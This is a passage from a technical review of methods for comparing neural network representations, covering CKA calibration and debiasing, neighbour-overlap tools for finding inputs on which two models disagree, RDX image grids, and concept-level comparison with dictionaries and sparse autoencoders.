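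They also dispute the conclusion drawn from CKA. The critical value for the best layer pair closely followed the chance baseline of the layers with the highest effective dimension. That baseline can grow faster with model size than the CKA score does. The table gives the average rank correlation between CKA and language-model size before and after calibration.

| Language models | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
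|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best pair, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. Calibration can therefore remove a trend that other reasonable choices would preserve, so the case against global convergence is weaker than it first appears. The case for convergence is also weak, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three model sizes each, too few for a trend to reach statistical significance. The trend also depends on preprocessing. For BLOOMZ at mid-depth, omitting a step that clips extreme activations changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

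Even after calibration, neighbour overlap can mislead when the collection is small, because an input's nearest neighbours may not closely resemble it. With 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are simply the closest 1%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours in increasingly large collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The vision-language overlap stayed stable when k was set to 1% of the collection's size.

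Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale, since a fixed k covers shorter distances in a denser collection. This clarifies the result without overturning it. Vision and language models agree about broad neighbourhoods but much less about fine ones. Koepke and colleagues found the same on ImageNet, where vision-language pairs reached 83–92% of the CKA score typical of two vision models but only 51–58% of the RSA score. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, which largely explains why CKA scores the two kinds of model as so similar.

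The rise with capability may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not continue the old trend, and a line fitted to the older models predicted their scores worse than a flat average would. The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks of language prediction and everyday inference.

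Even a real rise in similarity may not come from better models. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples from the same source. They also derived the correlation between what two such networks learn in a simple linear case. When signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.17 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many, and 0.5 with twice as many. More data can make networks less alike before it makes them more alike. They saw a similar dip in non-linear networks, and found that networks that generalised better were not always more similar.

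The evidence so far supports the view that vision and language models arrange inputs similarly at a coarse level. It is still unclear whether larger models are approaching one common representation, and the answer currently depends on the layers, preprocessing and number of neighbours that a researcher chooses.

### The inputs shape the score

Shuffling removes similarity that arises by chance, but not similarity between the networks that comes from the inputs themselves. If two photographs have nearly the same pixels, almost any early layer will give them similar activations, whatever it has learned.

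In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show how strong this effect can be. They made two scrambled copies of a trained ResNet-18 by adding random noise to its weights, then compared the copies' first layers on 20 small photographs. The CKA score was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained ResNet-18 and a version of it trained further on the same kind of photographs.

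Their correction starts from K₀, a table of similarities between the raw inputs. For each layer's similarity table K, they find the multiple of K₀ that fits it best and subtract it:

K − αK₀

They then remove negative eigenvalues from what is left and compare the results. The scrambled pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected.

Twenty photographs is a small sample, but a larger test gave a similar result. Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet-trained network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted the pairs that scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over the network's blocks, 24% of the pairs did so with ordinary CKA and 50% with the corrected version. In the third and fourth blocks, none did with ordinary CKA and all did with the corrected version, but neither measure worked in the last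 four blocks.

The correction also changes what the score measures. If two trained networks both group photographs by background colour, they share a real similarity, but the corrected score discounts it because it is already present in the pixels. The corrected score therefore suits a study of what networks add to their inputs, while the ordinary score is better for studying which inputs a layer places together, regardless of why.

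The choice of photographs affects similarity scores even when no random networks are involved. Li and Scheidegger drew a CKA heatmap of GoogLeNet for each image category, and the heatmaps differed. Some of the differences could be statistical, however. If each heatmap used only the 50 validation images of its category, the scores would be noisy, and layers with a high effective dimension would score high even by chance. Drawing several random sets of 50 images from mixed categories would show how much variation to expect from the sample size alone.

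*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA scores on ImageNet became stable at about ten images per category, or 10,000 in all. Scores from a non-linear version of CKA that focuses on close neighbours still varied slightly more with 30,000 images.

### A few distant inputs

A single extreme input can create the dominant direction that CKA mostly reflects. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a layer, copy it, and move some of the copy's points a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

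ρ/(1 − ρ) × (m²/v) × √D

where ρ is the share of points in one of the two groups, moved or unmoved, m is the distance of that group's average from the centre of the original layer, v is the average squared distance of all points from that centre, and D is the effective dimension. Suppose the layer has 50,000 images and an effective dimension of 100, and only one image, at a typical distance from the centre, moves. The limit is then about 10/50,000, or 0.0002, although the other 49,999 images have not moved at all.

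The image must be very far from the centre for the scores to approach this limit. In this example, CKA falls to about 0.7 once the image is about 70 times as far from the centre as is typical. Procrustes similarity, which does not square the singular values, falls that far at about 220 times the typical distance. With 1,024 images, the distances are only about 10 and 32 times the typical one. Large probe sets therefore give partial protection. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the blocks in some CKA heatmaps to a few dominant images.

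The movement may also make no difference to the network. If the points move in a direction that the next layer's weights map to zero, that layer's output stays the same. CKA can drop when a whole class moves away from the others, even if the same linear classifier still works equally well. Davari and colleagues also deliberately adjusted networks to raise or lower CKA without changing the networks' behavior much.

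Measures based on order are much less sensitive to a few inputs moving far. Moving one image changes its own list of neighbours and removes it from about k other lists, so neighbour overlap falls by roughly 2/n. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that compare the order of distances, for example whether an input is closer to a second input or to a third. If 2% of the inputs move, about 94% of such triplets contain none of them, so the score can't fall far below 0.94 however far those inputs move. But these measures also ignore large changes in distance that keep the order, even when the changes are real.

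If removing a handful of images changes a CKA score substantially, the score reflects those images more than the layer. Plotting each input's distance from the centre of the layer's activations is easy and reveals most of these cases.

### Copies of the same neuron

Repeating a feature can change a similarity score even though it adds no information. Four identical copies of a neuron affect distances as much as one neuron with twice the activation. For example, if a layer has two neurons whose activations form the square (±1, ±1), replacing the first neuron with four copies of it gives the same distances as the rectangle (±2, ±1). CKA between the original layer and the altered one is then 0.857 instead of 1. In a layer with 100 equally strong, uncorrelated neurons, making enough copies of one of them could bring CKA close to 0.1.

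Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that redundant neurons make raw RSA and CKA unreliable for deciding whether two networks have found the same solution. They prove that, under certain conditions, networks without redundant neurons that solve a sufficiently hard task must have matching individual features. But the proof does not determine how many copies of each feature a network contains. Linear regression can adjust its weights to compensate for the copies, while every copy contributes to an RSA or CKA score. Yamins and Nayebi describe ways to remove the redundant part before computing a score.

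Calling the copies irrelevant to the task is reasonable for a trained network. It is less clearly so for a network that is still learning, because copies strengthen a direction and so change what gradient descent fits first. Kornblith and colleagues based their objection to ignoring linear maps on this effect. As with the pixel correction, whether sensitivity to copies is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know.

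### Debiased CKA and Centered Kernel Distance

Much of CKA's chance baseline comes from comparing each input with itself. The diagonal of a similarity table holds squared lengths, which are always positive, so the diagonals of two unrelated tables still agree. Debiased CKA, for which Gröger and colleagues cite Murphy and colleagues (2024), sets these diagonals to zero. With K̃ and L̃ as the resulting tables, it replaces each dot product of centred tables in the CKA formula with

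H(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + S(K̃)S(L̃)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(K̃L̃)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where S adds up all the entries of a table. The second and third terms do the centring. The score is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)).

Shi and colleagues prove that this score averages exactly zero under random re-pairing, whatever the layers' effective dimensions, and that its typical size is √(2/(n(n − 3))). With 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers typically score within a few thousandths of zero, whereas ordinary CKA could give 0.67. Picking the highest score from 1,100 layer pairs would add only about 0.005 if chance scores were roughly normal. For most comparisons of activations, using this score is a simpler remedy than shuffling, but it works only for CKA and doesn't correct for outliers, copied neurons or similarity that comes from the input pixels.

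Debiased CKA is still not strictly unbiased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. The remaining bias matters most to neuroscientists, who can record only a small sample of an animal's neurons. Xiong and colleagues criticise corrections based on resampling because they find an empirical zero point but do not fix the bias from sampling few inputs or neurons.

Their alternative, Centered Kernel Distance, avoids this bias because its estimate leaves out two kinds of self-comparison, an input with itself and a neuron with itself. They also prove a limit on the variance of the estimated squared distance:

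variance ≤ C(δ²ε + ε²), with ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q

Here δ is the true distance, p and q are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two networks, and C depends on how extreme the activations can be. The complexity of the inputs does not appear in ε, so photographs do not necessarily require far more samples than simple patterns. With 1,024 inputs and 2,048 neurons from each network, doubling the number of inputs reduces ε by only a quarter, because half of ε comes from the sampling of neurons.

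For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, a researcher can record every neuron, so the correction for sampled neurons matters much less. The distance also has no fixed maximum. Xiong and colleagues do not recommend it over other measures in general. When the true distance is close to zero, estimating the error by resampling inputs and neurons, their usual method, becomes unreliable, and they suggest alternatives such as a shuffling test.

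Several calculations are now called CKA. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) lists three choices that distinguish them: how to measure similarity between inputs, which estimator to use, and whether to report the cosine or the angle. In its comparison on artificial data, the versions gave different results as noise increased. A published CKA of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without the version, the number of inputs and a baseline for those layers.

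## Finding the inputs on which two models disagree

A user comparing two aligned maps side by side has to spot the differences by eye, among as many as 50,000 points. Several tools search for differences automatically by measuring how much each input's neighbours change from one model to the other, then listing the inputs or groups that change most. Their developers describe them as tools for comparing embeddings, meaning any tables with a row of numbers for each item, such as a word or an image. An activation matrix is one example.

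Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019), in *Embedding Comparator*, interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings. Eleven of them compared the nearest neighbours of particular items. They chose the items from their own knowledge, by guessing where the models would differ, or at random, and many worried about missing something unexpected or seeming to cherry-pick. One interviewee had given up t-SNE because a persistent user could get it to show almost anything, and another hesitated to use Procrustes alignment again because it only sometimes gave the expected result. Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022), in *Emblaze*, interviewed nine experts, one of whom wanted to "identify the points that move the most".

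### Ranking inputs by their shared neighbours

Embedding Comparator takes the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, in its Jaccard form, and leaves out the final averaging. Each input i keeps its own score:

S(i) = |N(X, i) ∩ N(Y, i)| / |N(X, i) ∪ N(Y, i)|

By default, the neighbour lists contain 50 items. Computing the score doesn't require a map, rotation or matching widths, and the result is the same every time. The tool opens with two columns of items, one starting from the lowest score and the other from the highest. Under each item, it lists the neighbours the models share and those that only one model has.

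In one case study, a researcher compared word embeddings before and after training them further to tell good film reviews from bad ones. As expected, the neighbours of "bore" changed from words like "carrying" to words like "boring". "Generous" also became more negative, which few people would have thought to check. The researcher traced this change to reviews that called two stars out of ten generous.

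The number of neighbours affects what the score can detect. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per category, so if both layers group a category tightly, an image's 50 nearest neighbours in each layer include the other 49 images in its category. The score is then at least 49/51, or about 0.96, even if the category is near wolves in one layer and near trucks in the other. A longer neighbour list would reveal this difference. Users of Embedding Comparator can change the length with a slider.

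Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues (2019), in *embComp*, summarise such local scores for the whole collection. Their overlap plot has a column for each length of neighbour list and, within each column, a box for every possible number of shared neighbours. The colour of a box shows how many items it contains, and clicking on it selects them. Three other scores help explain a low overlap:

- Spread takes an item's n nearest neighbours in one model and gives the worst rank that any of them has in the other. If nine of a dog's ten nearest neighbours stay in the top ten and the tenth falls to 4,000th place, the spread is 4,000.
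- Neighbour distance is the distance from an item to its k-th neighbour, which shows whether the item is isolated.
- Density counts the items within a fixed radius, set to the average distance to the k-th neighbour in that model. In a crowded region, a small movement can change many ranks.

Heimerl and colleagues used embComp to compare two embeddings of 1,477 research papers, one built from the abstracts and the other from the full texts. Only 29 papers had the same nearest neighbour in both, compared with about one expected for two unrelated embeddings. They then looked at papers whose 30 nearest neighbours were completely different in the two embeddings. For a paper on visualising documents, the nearest papers by abstract were about high-dimensional data in general, while the nearest by full text were about visualising text. They took this and similar cases as a sign that the full texts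 separate topics more finely.

A large difference can also come from the data. The neighbours of "parent" were "child" and "mother" in early English books, but "subsidiary" and "acquisition" in Wikipedia. Heimerl and colleagues attribute this mostly to Wikipedia's many articles about companies, and less to a change in the language.

### Finding groups that change together

Emblaze shows one map at a time and animates the points from one model's map to the next. For each point it can draw a "Star Trail", a line from the old position to the new one, and the line becomes wider and more opaque as the share of changed neighbours rises:

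1 − |N(X, i) ∩ N(Y, i)| / k

Emblaze finds these neighbours (100 by default) in the original embeddings, so a point that moves across the screen only because of the mapping or the rotation gets a faint trail.

It also suggests groups to inspect. For each input it records G, the neighbours gained between the first model and the second, and L, the neighbours lost. The distance between two inputs x and y is

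d(x, y) = ½ [J(G(x), G(y)) + J(L(x), L(y))]

where J is the Jaccard distance. If two photographs of huskies lose the same wolves and gain the same sledges, d is 0, however far apart the photographs are on the map. Emblaze merges inputs with small distances into clusters of various sizes. It ranks the clusters by how consistent their gains and losses are, how much the neighbour relations inside the cluster have changed, and how much the members' neighbours overlap. It also favours clusters near the part of the map that the user is viewing.

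A language researcher tried this on 5,000 entries from a collection of common-sense facts, comparing a language model before and after further training. One suggested group contained 17 musical instruments. By following the trails, the researcher found that rarer instruments, such as the bagpipe and piccolo, had joined the group after training.

With lists of 100 neighbours, Emblaze could detect that a category of 50 images had moved as a block. It could miss the move if the group were larger than the neighbour lists, because every member would keep the same neighbours.

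### Do people find more with these tools?

Boggust and colleagues asked 15 people with experience of embeddings to compare word embeddings from books of 1800–1810 and 1990–2000. Each participant spent half the session using Embedding Comparator and half using a programming notebook with code for drawing maps and listing neighbours. The researchers randomised the order.

| Average per participant | Embedding Comparator | Notebook |
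|---|---|---|
| Time to first insight | 1 min 16 s | 8 min 13 s |
| Insights | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Theories about the causes | 1.7 | 0.3 |

All three differences were statistically significant. However, an "insight" was any statement, correct or not, that an item or type of item was meaningfully similar or different in the two embeddings. The notebook was also a weak baseline. Three participants wrote no code of their own, and nine mostly thought of words that might have changed and looked them up. One participant wrote a neighbour-overlap score, but it was too slow to run on more than 40 words. Participants often credited the sorted list, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having every word scored in advance.

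Arendt, Nur and colleagues (2020), in *Parallel Embeddings*, ran a user study whose questions had right answers. Their tool makes a two-dimensional UMAP map of each representation, divides it into clusters, and draws lines to show how groups of images split and merge from one map to the next. They compared it with TensorBoard Embedding Projector, a widely available map viewer, open in two windows. Twenty-four graduate students used both tools to study a classifier of ten dog breeds. Half compared the network after 2 and 20 epochs of training, when its accuracy was 76.9% and 80.3%, and half compared two of its layers. They had to name the breeds that the network most often got right or wrong, and those on which it had improved or got worse.

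Students generally gave more accurate answers with Parallel Embeddings, but the difference was clear on only one of the four accuracy measures, which was how many of the breeds that had improved or got worse they found. They were also faster at this task, and faster overall when comparing epochs, but not clearly faster when comparing layers.

The result is weak evidence about UMAP Tour because students using the two separate windows had to find each photograph in both by hand, whereas UMAP Tour links its two views. A simple table of the network's errors by breed would also have answered most of the questions without a map.

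The evidence for the other tools comes from small demonstrations. Heimerl and colleagues operated embComp themselves while three language experts directed the analysis, and two of the experts said that the overview plots took time to learn. Sivaraman and colleagues watched three machine-learning experts use Emblaze on their own data. One expert found that a mammogram patch labelled as a lesion lay among patches of normal tissue in four of five maps, and concluded that the label was probably wrong. All three found the suggested groups very useful, but Sivaraman and colleagues note that the experts had no other tool to compare with Emblaze. The main text of Li and Scheidegger's UMAP Tour paper reports no user study.

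There is therefore fair evidence that people get started faster when a tool sorts the differences for them. These studies have not tested whether people also reach more accurate conclusions about a network than they would with linked, aligned maps.

### Representational Difference Explanations

*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) presents each difference between two models as a small grid of images that one model groups together and the other does not. A list of inputs with changed neighbours, by contrast, leaves the user to work out what the inputs have in common. The method, RDX, works directly on two activation matrices, A and B, and needs no training.

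RDX first measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and replaces each distance with a rank, so that models with different scales can be compared. If the wolf is the dog's third-nearest neighbour in A, then D_A for that pair is 3.

The next step compares the two ranks with a "locally biased" difference function:

G = tanh(γ (D_A − D_B) / min(D_A, D_B))

G is negative when the pair is closer in A. The function tanh keeps it between −1 and 1, and γ, which Kondapaneni and colleagues set to 0.05 or 0.1, controls how quickly it reaches those limits. RDX then turns G into an affinity, F = exp(−5G), which is high for pairs that are close only in A. With γ = 0.1, some examples are:

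| Rank in A | Rank in B | Difference in rank | G | Affinity F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | −100 | −1.00 | 148 |
| 500 | 600 | −100 | −0.02 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.10 | 1.6 |
| 101 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

The first two pairs both differ by 100 places, but dividing the difference by the smaller rank gives the first pair an affinity more than 100 times that of the second. This is reasonable because an input's nearest neighbour in A that ranks 101st in B has probably left the input's immediate group, while the 500th and 600th neighbours are both distant. However, the division also makes a swap between first and second place count for more than a move from 500th to 600th, although such a swap could easily be noise.

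The dog may rank differently among the wolf's neighbours than the wolf does among the dog's, so RDX averages the two affinities. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the affinities as the strengths of links in a network. Spectral clustering uses eigenvectors to approximate the division into reasonably balanced groups that cuts the least total link strength. To produce m grids, RDX makes m + 1 clusters and discards the one with the lowest average affinity, which should contain mostly inputs that the two models treat alike.

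A cluster can still contain too many images to show, so RDX adds up each image's affinities to its k closest partners in the cluster. It then shows the image with the highest total, along with those partners, in a 3 × 3 grid. Swapping A and B gives the groups that only the other model has.

Other methods look for such groups in tables of similarities. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) subtracts one model's table from the other's and takes the main eigenvectors of the result. Suppose model A treats a dog and a wolf as identical and a truck as unrelated, while model B treats all three as unrelated. Leaving out a constant factor, the difference is

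[[1, 1, 0], [1, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]] − [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]] = [[0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0]]

Its largest eigenvalue is 1, with an eigenvector proportional to (1, 1, 0). The two equal entries identify the dog and the wolf as the group that only A has. *KODA* (2026) treats the same task as an optimisation problem, searching for groups that are strongly clustered in one model and weakly clustered in the other.

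### Testing RDX on known and unknown differences

Kondapaneni and colleagues first trained a small network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and compared an early version (94% accuracy) with the final one (98%). They also tried existing methods, including dictionary learning, which breaks activations down into recurring components. One of these methods produced practically the same image grids for both versions. Another made the weaker version appear to separate the digits better. RDX showed oddly written digits of different kinds that only the early version grouped together. It also showed difficult 3s and 5s, but no 8s, that only the final version grouped correctly. This matched a separate check, in which simple classifiers trained on the two versions agreed on 98% of the 8s but only 95% of the 3s and 5s.

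In other tests, the researchers created the difference themselves by training two networks on upright and vertically flipped digits. The flipped digits kept their usual labels in the first network and had new labels in the second. RDX correctly showed that the first network mixed upright and flipped 6s, 7s and 9s, while the second kept flipped digits in separate groups.

In the bird test, a model scored each photograph on 112 named features, and the researchers used these scores as each photograph's representation. They then made a much smaller change than in the previous test, deleting only the score for "spotted wing". RDX's grids for the full version contained mostly birds with spotted wings, while its grids for the reduced version mixed birds with and without them. The grids from dictionary learning looked the same for both versions and had nothing to do with spots.

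To find a difference that nobody had planted, Kondapaneni and colleagues compared DINO and DINOv2, two image models trained without labels, on photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. Only DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and for gibbons with white fur on the face. The groups found only in DINO, such as siamangs on grass, animals behind fences and blurry images, seemed to depend more on the setting or the picture quality. They suggest that DINO is more sensitive to the background, which is plausible but rests on their interpretation of a few grids of nine images.

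To score the grids, they defined the binary success rate as the share of image pairs within A's grids that have a lower rank in A than in B. Random pairs from two unrelated models would score about 0.5. RDX scored higher than the existing methods, but it builds its grids from pairs of this kind, and the researchers chose γ to maximize the rate on one comparison in each group of experiments. The recovered flips and spotted wings are therefore better evidence that the method works.

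Two sets of grids can also have the same success rate but contain different kinds of images. When one network had learned to label every 5 as a 3, the standard version of RDX produced three grids of 3s that only an unmodified network grouped cleanly. A version that used scaled distances instead of ranks produced one such grid and two unrelated ones. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore advise against optimising the rate directly and recommend always looking at the images.

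The differences that RDX finds may matter little for classification. Simple classifiers trained on DINO and DINOv2 were almost equally accurate on the primates, at 91.8% and 92.1%. The researchers also used four species of maple to compare CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, with a version trained further on nature photographs. The further training raised accuracy from 75.2% to 79.6%, but only some of the grids matched differences in the classifiers' answers. On one grid, mostly of silver maples near rocks and water, the classifier for the further-trained model got eight of nine images right, while the classifier for the original CLIP got four. Both classifiers did reasonably well on two other grids.

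RDX also requires a lot of memory, because it stores a rank for every pair of inputs. Kondapaneni and colleagues ran it on about 5,000 images in 33 seconds. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each table of pairwise values would take about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and RDX needs several tables. A grid also cannot easily show a property that comes in degrees, such as roundness.

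RDX will produce grids even if the two models differ only by chance. Comparing two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights would show what such grids look like. If the grids for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 looked no more coherent than those, they would be weak evidence of a difference between the architectures.

### Aligning the models first

Two models may contain the same information but give it different emphasis. Kondapaneni and colleagues can remove such differences by learning a linear map M that maximizes the linear CKA between AM and B. They fit M on 70% of the inputs and keep the version that gives the highest CKA on the other 30%. RDX then compares AM with B.

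M can stretch and squeeze the activations as well as rotate them. In the dog, wolf and truck example, dividing layer A's first neuron by 15 brought the truck closer to the wolf than the dog was. Without alignment, RDX would register this as a difference, but a well-fitted M would remove the difference by undoing the division.

The same thing happened with the maples. Without alignment, RDX found a group of trees in autumn colours that CLIP clustered more tightly than the retrained model did. After alignment, the group no longer appeared. Both models could represent autumn colours, but the retrained one gave them less weight. A difference in emphasis is a less likely explanation for the gibbons, because only DINOv2 separated the white-faced ones from the tan ones even after the researchers had aligned DINO to it.

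Alignment can hide differences in which inputs the models place together, as can a similarity measure that is unaffected by linear maps. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that two different maps could fit equally well and lead to different grids. CKA mostly reflects the directions of largest variation, so a map fitted to increase it may leave some differences in how strongly the models emphasize the smaller ones.

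## Comparing two models concept by concept

A grid from RDX shows nine images that one model groups together, but the user still has to guess what the model responds to in them. Other methods first split a layer's activations into concepts, such as "bird's tail" or "sky in the background", and then check whether a second model has the same ones. This can reveal a single concept that one layer lacks, even if the two layers otherwise arrange images alike. Splitting the activations also adds a source of error, because there are many ways to do it.

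### Matching single neurons

The simplest candidate for a concept is a neuron. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from different random weights. They correlated the filters of two copies over the ImageNet validation images and paired each filter with its best match. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to almost 1. The average was highest in that layer and lowest in the fourth.

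They also tried giving every filter a partner of its own, but some of these forced pairs were much worse matches. One network might use six filters to cover the variety of human faces and another only five, leaving one filter unmatched even though both networks represent faces equally well. Pairing neurons cannot distinguish this case from one where a network lacks the concept.

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues extended the search to eight vision models, including three ResNet-50s trained in different ways, two transformers and three image generators. They had a generator make 1,600 images and correlated its filters with those of each image-recognition model, across images and positions. A pair counted only if each filter was among the other's five best matches. Filters that matched the same generator filter in every model formed a "Rosetta Neuron". After near-duplicates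 were merged, there were typically about 50 shared concepts, including outlines, colours and parts of objects. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) looks for Rosetta Neurons in language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The shared concepts are striking given how differently the models were trained, but the search doesn't find concepts that only one model has, or measure how much of each model the 50 shared concepts account for.

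### Splitting activations into concepts

Dictionary learning lets a concept involve many neurons. It approximates the activation matrix as a product:

A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a concept direction, a pattern of activation across the neurons. U has a row for each input and a column for each concept, and each entry is the strength of that concept in that input. Researchers find out what a concept means by looking at the images with the highest strengths in its column.

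The dog, wolf and truck from the first section need only two concepts:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength for dog | 10 | 0 |
| Strength for wolf | 15 | 0 |
| Strength for truck | 0 | 15 |
| Direction in layer A | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Direction in layer B | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, 0.2) |

The wolf's activations in layer B, for example, are 15 × (0.6, 0.8) = (9, 12). The same strengths reproduce both layers exactly, so we can compare strengths without matching neurons.

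Another split, with directions (0, 1) and (1, 0), also reproduces layer A exactly, but it gives the truck a strength of 15 for both concepts. Concept 1 is then no longer specific to animals, because the truck has as much of it as the wolf. Dictionary methods need an extra condition to choose between such splits. Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers, but both splits meet that condition. A preference for sparsity, meaning few active concepts per input, selects the first split.

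A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a sparse dictionary. In the version that Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) use in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

Z = TopK((A − b)E), Â = ZD

The encoder E turns activations A into strengths Z, after subtracting a learned constant b. TopK keeps the K largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D contains the concept directions, and training makes the reconstruction Â as close to A as possible. Other versions replace TopK with an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the strengths and pushes small ones to zero.

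Researchers usually give the dictionary more concepts than the layer has neurons because of the superposition hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, as long as few are active at once.

### Predicting one model's concepts from another

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (RSVC) (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), by the researchers who developed RDX, presents a method based on dictionaries. For each class, the method takes the images that a model assigns to it and cuts each one into 16 patches, since a patch is more likely than a whole image to contain just one concept. It then extracts ten concepts per class from each model with forms of non-negative matrix factorisation.

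Correlating the two models' strengths directly can miss a match. One dictionary may combine a dog's ears and snout in one concept while the other separates them. RSVC therefore predicts the concept strengths of model 1 from all the activations of model 2, by choosing weights M that minimise

(1/n)‖A₂M − U₁‖² + λ‖M‖₁

where ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets many weights to zero, so that the prediction relies on few neurons. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and true strengths on images that the regression has not used.

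Regression can amplify a faint signal, so RSVC, like CCA, can give a high score to a concept that model 2 represents only weakly.

To check the method on a known difference, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on bird photographs and pasted a small pink square onto some of them. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of common eiders, a kind of duck, so it helped to identify them. In the second network's data, it appeared on half the photographs regardless of species, so it didn't help. The first network developed a concept for the square, which the second network's activations failed to predict (the similarity was about 0). Similarity stayed high for two other concepts, the bird's black-and-white pattern and the water behind it, so the networks did not differ in every respect.

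A natural difference is harder to show, because two different concepts can be strongest in the same images. The regression minimises squared error, which gives the most weight to the largest strengths, so it may get the top ten images right while failing on the rest. RSVC therefore also shows the images whose strengths the regression overestimates and underestimates most.

In one such comparison, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting barbells. The prediction of this concept from ViT-S, a small vision transformer, was too high for weight plates and gym equipment and too low for people around the equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that ViT-S has no feature for hands lifting weights. That is a reasonable reading of the images, but a low score shows only that a sparse linear prediction failed. ViT-S might encode the same concept non-linearly.

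Most concepts in the four pairs of models they compared had a similarity above about 0.6. When they fine-tuned DINO and MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, on bird photographs, the average similarity between the two models was 0.80. Two copies of DINO fine-tuned with different random seeds scored 0.89, so more than half of the DINO and MAE pair's shortfall from a perfect score also appeared between copies of the same model.

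### Does a missing concept change the predictions?

A low similarity score may come from images for which the concept hardly matters. Kondapaneni and colleagues check this with a replacement test:

1. Take the concept strengths U₁ of model 1 and replace one column with the strengths predicted from model 2.
2. Multiply the result by W₁ to turn it back into activations.
3. Pass these activations through model 1's final classification layer.
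4. Compare the output with a second run, in which the replacement column comes from model 1's own activations. This baseline accounts for the ordinary errors of regression.

The less similar a concept was, the more its replacement changed the activations. If the concept was important to model 1's decisions, lower similarity also led to larger changes in the output probabilities and more changes in model 1's predicted labels. Replacing unimportant concepts had no visible effect on the output probabilities, even when they were predicted poorly.

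The test links a representational difference to behaviour more directly than the image grids do. But it measures how much model 1 relies on a concept, and model 2 may perform well without it. ViT-S lacks the barbell concept but is slightly more accurate on ImageNet overall, at 81.3% against 79.8% for the ResNet-50. The test also uses activations rebuilt from the ten concepts, so it leaves out anything they don't capture.

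The researchers also had to choose how many concepts to extract. When they extracted 20 per class instead of 10, reconstruction improved, but the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately. A count of concepts "unique" to a model therefore means little unless the dictionary size is also reported.

### One dictionary for several models

A shared dictionary removes the need to match concepts afterwards. Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal sparse autoencoder with 6,144 concepts on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images with text) and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each numbered concept is meant to be the same in all three. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder converts its activations for a batch of images into concept strengths, and all three decoders are trained to reconstruct their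 own models' activations from those strengths.

The autoencoder could reconstruct each model's activations from the others' to some extent, though it did best within the same model. To see which concepts were shared, the researchers counted how often each concept "fired", meaning that its strength passed a threshold. If pᵢ is the share of a concept's firings that occur in model i, its firing entropy is

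−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

This measure is 1 if the concept fires equally often in all three models, 0.63 if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 concepts had values close to 1, and a second group had values around 0.6.

A concept with equal counts across models can still fire on different images. On average, when a concept fired in DINOv2, it fired in both other models on the same input only 27% of the time. The figures for SigLIP and the ViT were 34% and 33%. For the hundred or so most important concepts, the figures were 50–80%.

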